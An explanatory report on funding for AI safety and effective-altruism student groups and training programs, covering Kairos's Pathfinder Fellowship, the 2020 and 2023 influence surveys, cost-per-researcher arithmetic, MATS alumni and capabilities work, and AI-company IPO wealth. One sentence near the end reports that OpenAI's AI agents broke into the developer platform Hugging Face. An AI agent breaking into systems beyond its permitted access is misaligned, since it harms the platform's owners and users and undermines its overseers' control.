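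On the same day, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced a replacement program run by Kairos. Each group gets $500 to start with, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organizers draw up with help from their mentors, who are experienced organizers and hold regular calls with the fellows. Kairos also runs workshops and gives fellows access to a library of advice on running a group. Some graduate students can receive stipends, but undergraduates can't.

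Covarrubias and Topaz expected the bar for acceptance and the funding amounts to stay about the same, with slightly different criteria. Groups without their own legal entity would get a payment card with a spending limit instead of money in an organizer's personal bank account. That should simplify organizers' taxes and make spending easier to track.

Organizers who want money without mentoring can apply for a separate grant, but Pathfinder usually expects newcomers to complete the fellowship first. Open Philanthropy's program, by contrast, gave organizers money and left them to find their own advice. The change probably helps beginners, and it also gives Kairos much more influence over how new groups run.

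Kairos reported in 2026 that the Pathfinder program had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, and that Coefficient Giving had committed $50 million to it over two years. Kairos has grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12, and aims to have 18 by the end of the year. It is setting up a dedicated groups team, and plans to start new groups at top universities and pay regional organizers who each look after several groups.

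Kairos is expanding partly because young people now seem to become useful sooner. It once expected the participants it considers most promising, roughly the top 30% of Pathfinder fellows, to take one to three years to start making a difference. It now estimates five to nine months, and attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some people to leave university early. The estimate doesn't apply to the average member of a student group.

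The $50 million covers student groups as well as SPAR, a residency, workshops, a database of job candidates and a new program to start organizations. Kairos has not published the groups' share. One commenter on the Kairos announcement worried that it was taking on too many new directions at once. Rose's team stopped funding student groups directly partly because it had too much else to do, and Kairos could run into the same problem, though a dedicated groups team should help.

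### Less support, or different people choosing?

| New applications for | Until December 2024 | January to July 2025 | After July 22, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism groups' expenses | Open Philanthropy or CEA | CEA | CEA |
| AI safety groups' expenses | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Kairos |
| Part-time undergraduate stipends | Open Philanthropy | None | None |
| Graduate stipends, effective altruism groups | Open Philanthropy | None | None |
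| Graduate stipends, AI safety groups | Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy | Kairos, for some students |

Undergraduates lost support because nobody replaced their stipends. For AI safety groups as a whole, support has probably grown. Kairos works with many more organizers than it used to, and it provides mentoring, which Open Philanthropy never did. The money each group gets is harder to compare. In the first half of 2025, Open Philanthropy said typical expense requests were $2,000 to $10,000 a year, well below the earlier upper figure of $40,000. Effective altruism groups had left the program by then, so the drop may reflect a different mix of applicants rather than a cut.

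CEA and Kairos now choose which groups to support, but much of their money still comes from Coefficient Giving. Kairos also thanked the funder's capacity-building team, and Bergal in particular, for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind Kairos's expansion. When the EA Infrastructure Fund withdrew from most university funding in 2022, its managers warned that leaving more decisions to one funder would make mistakes more likely to repeat across groups. The handovers bring in new decision-makers, but each now handles most groups of one kind, so an AI safety group that Kairos turns down has few obvious alternatives.

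Student groups outside effective altruism and AI safety are worse off. Open Philanthropy's program had also covered biosecurity and forecasting. In December 2024, Saul Munn asked under Rose's post what would happen to university forecasting clubs. Those clubs could still apply to the team until July 2025. Coefficient Giving now sends effective altruism groups to CEA, AI safety groups to Kairos, and organizations with full-time staff to its general application form, but it names no funder for student-run forecasting clubs.

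## Is there evidence that these grants work?

There is reasonable evidence that programs the team funded influenced many people who now work on catastrophic risks. It is much less clear how many of them would have entered the field anyway, and no published study measures how much their work has reduced the risks. Most of the evidence comes from the funder or its grantees.

### The 2020 survey

When Rose joined Open Philanthropy in 2020, Zabel and a colleague, Morgan Davis, had already begun planning a survey of promising people in the field. Rose took over Davis's part. The survey ran from September to November 2020, and Rose published the results in seven posts, six of them between August 23 and September 9, 2021. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to know which efforts had helped people into work on the long-run future, so it could make better grants.

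The team invited 242 people to take the survey, and 217 answered. Each was paid $200 for roughly three hours' work. Open Philanthropy had asked well-connected advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and other fields to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had come to attention since mid-2017. One guideline was that an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favorite organization to keep the person from being barred from the field. Some advisers worked for organizations that the survey asked about. The resulting group was elite. By Open Philanthropy's count, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39% had a doctorate or were pursuing one.

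Respondents first listed, in their own words, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. They could list anything, including a parent or a generous temperament. Then they rated 34 organizations, bodies of writing and meeting places, and picked the three that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy gave one point for slight help, three for help and ten for a lot of help, with matching negative scores for hindrance.

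Each respondent's answers counted in proportion to advisers' estimates of the value of that person's career, so someone with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights of 50. Rose admitted that ranking people this way felt "weird and risky". The weighting changed most results only moderately.

Organizations got 60–70% of the credit, books and other content 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. When an open-ended question asked for the four biggest influences, respondents could also name individuals, and conversations with specific people got about 30% of the credit and organizations about 40%. The highest-scoring of the 34 efforts got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than a tenth of the total. The team had thought a few efforts might have had more than 100 times the effect of the rest.

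Respondents rarely reported harm. Negative scores made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34. Organizations and writings from the rationalist community, which tries to improve human reasoning and overlaps with effective altruism, tended to draw more complaints than the others.

Open Philanthropy reports that about 36% of respondents first encountered these ideas partly through someone they knew. No single person introduced more than two respondents, so these introductions didn't depend on a few prolific recruiters. The median respondent first heard the ideas in 2015 and came to the advisers' attention two to four years later.

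Open Philanthropy found that university groups received 64% of the points that went to groups of any kind, or 76% after weighting. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% after weighting. These groups were older than many others, which gave them more time to influence people. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they praised, and some said the group had helped them through that role. Running a group may therefore help a career more than attending one. This is relevant to the team's later decision to stop paying undergraduate organizers.

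### Who the survey missed

Rose described the results as "primarily data about success stories" and warned that they would reveal little about people whom the programs had repelled. The low rate of harm reported by respondents is therefore weak evidence about harm to everyone else. Suppose 100 students visit a club, five later enter the field, and 20 find the club so off-putting that they avoid the subject for good. A survey of people in the field would reach only the five, who would probably praise the club.

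The survey also lacked a comparison group of similar people who never encountered the programs. Respondents had to imagine their lives without a given book or club, which is hard to do consistently. Rose checked 50 sets of answers and found that about 20% were inconsistent. These respondents left an organization, book or group out of their four biggest influences, then ranked it above one they had included.

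The rankings also depended on how the questions were asked. Local groups came first or tied for first when people answered in their own words, but fourth or seventh when they were given the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second with the list and 13th or 15th without it. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's high scores, because it had run the survey and could see who gave each answer.

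### The 2023 survey

The team ran a similar survey in 2023. Bergal reported in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 60% of the 329 respondents named at least one program or organization the team was funding among their four biggest influences. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

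The 60% is impressive, but it includes everyone who named at least one funded program among up to four answers. If everyone gave four answers, as few as 15% of the answers could have been funded programs. The team also found some respondents through capacity-building organizations, so it is less surprising that they credited such organizations. Bergal acknowledged this and said the team tries to correct for it when using the data.

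The results mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, and the team's spending has changed a lot since then. Only six respondents named MATS and five named the online AI safety course that BlueDot Impact went on to run, and both organizations are now among the team's biggest grantees. Both programs were new at the time, so the low counts aren't evidence against them, but the survey is much better evidence for funding university groups and 80,000 Hours than for some of the largest recent grants.

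### The cost of an added person

Bergal's main theoretical argument is that recruitment multiplies a person's effect. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has almost doubled their lifetime contribution. The argument holds only if the friend would otherwise have done something less useful, so any estimate of value for money depends on the counterfactual.

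If a program costs $1 million and 20 of its participants later enter the field, it appears to have spent $50,000 per entrant.

| Share who would not have entered otherwise | People added | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | $50,000 |
| Half | 10 | $100,000 |
| A quarter | 5 | $200,000 |

A program can also help people start sooner. If all 20 would have entered the field anyway but the program got them there six months earlier, the same $1 million would buy ten extra years of work, at $100,000 a year. If ten of them would otherwise have stayed out and each works in the field for ten years, it would buy 100 extra years, at $10,000 a year, even though the list of graduates would be the same in both cases.

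Bergal's interviews include examples of both effects. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, the AI safety organization he runs, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS." Julian Hazell, who worked on AI governance grants at the funder, thought he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Bergal chose these people because she thought their work was valuable, so we can't tell from their stories which effect is more common.

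An older evaluation by CEA started with group members instead of successful careers. CEA surveyed 145 members of groups that had received ten of its larger grants in 2019. It judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism, and rated the group's effect on each person's path as weak in 64 cases, moderate in 19 and strong in 3. Even though CEA was evaluating its own grants, it found a moderate or strong effect on only about 15% of the members surveyed. A few strong cases could still justify the money if those people do exceptional work.

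### Kairos's count

The most recent figures come from Kairos, which in 2026 identified around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in one of its programs. Staff had an AI agent search for past participants who now work in the field, then checked each match by hand and excluded employers they didn't consider committed enough to safety.

Kairos called the number conservative, which is plausible as a count of jobs, since an automated search will miss some people. But it didn't report how many participants it had searched for, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It believes that a large fraction of the 80 owe their move mainly to Kairos, though it published no estimate of that fraction. As evidence, it cites surveys before and after its programs and the fact that many had used no other AI safety program. Kairos released these figures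 while announcing its new grant from Coefficient Giving and advertising jobs, so it had a strong incentive to present them favorably.

Adding up such counts would also exaggerate the total, because several programs can count the same person. Adam Kaufman, another of Bergal's interviewees, joined a Harvard AI safety group, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, went through MATS and then got a job at Redwood. The group, the retreat and MATS could each count him.

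Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants, perhaps the top 10% in its research program SPAR, now become useful within five to nine months. This estimate may be too low if it relies on recent groups, because people who need two years wouldn't be counted yet. Speed matters to the case for these grants. One commenter on Bergal's post expected about half of newcomers to fall permanently behind AI systems in research ability, and argued for spending less on the earliest stages of recruitment. Bergal replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year.

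Kairos could test its effect more directly by tracking the careers of applicants it narrowly accepted to SPAR and comparing them with those it narrowly rejected. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round and expected to accept well over 500 people. This comparison would avoid the delay to useful work that led Rose to decline a randomized trial of translation grants.

### Do the programs feed AI companies?

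Some people who train in AI safety later do capabilities work, which means helping make AI more powerful. Critics worry that the team is subsidizing the companies whose products it considers dangerous.

Commenters on Bergal's post gave two sets of figures for MATS alumni. In the first, 49% worked on making AI systems safe or controllable, 29% did alignment research independently and 1.4% worked on capabilities. Without the independent researchers, there were about 35 safety workers for each capabilities worker. In the second, a commenter who wrote of "our alumni" put the ratio at eight to one. Either the two counts used different definitions, or more alumni have moved into capabilities work.

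Both ratios may be less reassuring than they look, because they count each person equally. Far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so one extra safety researcher should make more difference than one extra capabilities researcher. But Kairos assumes that a small number of exceptional people do most of the good. If so, a small number of exceptional people at AI companies could also do most of the harm, and an average ratio would not reflect that.

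One commenter made the broader accusation that efforts to build a field around catastrophic risk had helped to bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the overall effect was negative. He argued that anyone who blames the field for those companies should also credit it with a long public record of taking the danger seriously. Bergal agreed with much of this. She thought that without the movement, the world would have gained little time and would have faced the same risks with less awareness of them. She also thought that AI now attracts so much money and interest that future programs can speed it up only slightly.

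Her point about the future is more convincing than her account of the past, which depends on guessing how AI would have developed without the movement. But it doesn't settle which jobs count as successes. Habryka's rough test was whether a program sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand what is happening. A safety job at an AI company might count as a failure by that test, but as a major success in the 2020 survey. OpenAI scored much higher after weighting, because advisers tended to give its employees high weights and those employees credited OpenAI with increasing the good they could do.

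### Too few grantmakers, and one large funder

Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in May 2026 that a new colleague on its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He argued that without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and had 11 staff in March 2026, which is roughly $14 million per person.

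A commenter named Scott doubted that money had to go unspent. He listed five organizations, including MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which moves millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organization may have a funding gap because it wants other donors, because its extra spending would fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because staff haven't had time to look at it again. He also expected new hires to spend much of their time deciding what the field lacks and finding people to start it, which takes longer than judging applications. This answers part of Scott's objection, but it also means that some of the money is idle because the funder prefers to wait for better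 uses. The funder could spend that money without hiring anyone if it lowered its bar.

The wish for other donors reflects how much the field relies on one. Coefficient Giving pays for training programs, funds many of the organizations that hire their graduates, and runs the surveys used to judge the results. It also hires from the same pool. Two of the people whose careers Bergal presented as evidence were her colleagues, and six survey respondents in 2020 worked at or closely with Open Philanthropy. When Muehlhauser named four grantmakers he had hired straight from university or soon after, a commenter pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Specialist staff with private information about grantees may well choose better than outsiders would, but few people are in a position to notice if those staff share a mistaken idea of who is promising.

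### New money from AI companies

New donors could reduce this dependence. In a September 2026 interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026), Berger said he expected AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic went public in November. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund.

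This would replace some of the reliance on Good Ventures with reliance on AI companies' share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gave the example of Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. OpenAI brought in Redwood after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. If money for such investigators comes from AI fortunes, a fall in the companies' value would also cut the budget for checking on them. A second problem is that donors would be paying for scrutiny of the companies that made them rich.

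More money would also make capable people scarcer relative to funding. One commenter on Bergal's post saw this as a reason to expand capacity building immediately, since new programs take time to produce results. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which introduced a July debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, was more skeptical. The magazine, an early grantee of Rose's outreach program, thought the technology industry had a mixed record with windfalls. It asked whether there were enough talented people to absorb the money, and whether the search for them had become an obsession.

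Much of the money hasn't arrived yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and it's uncertain which causes they will choose.
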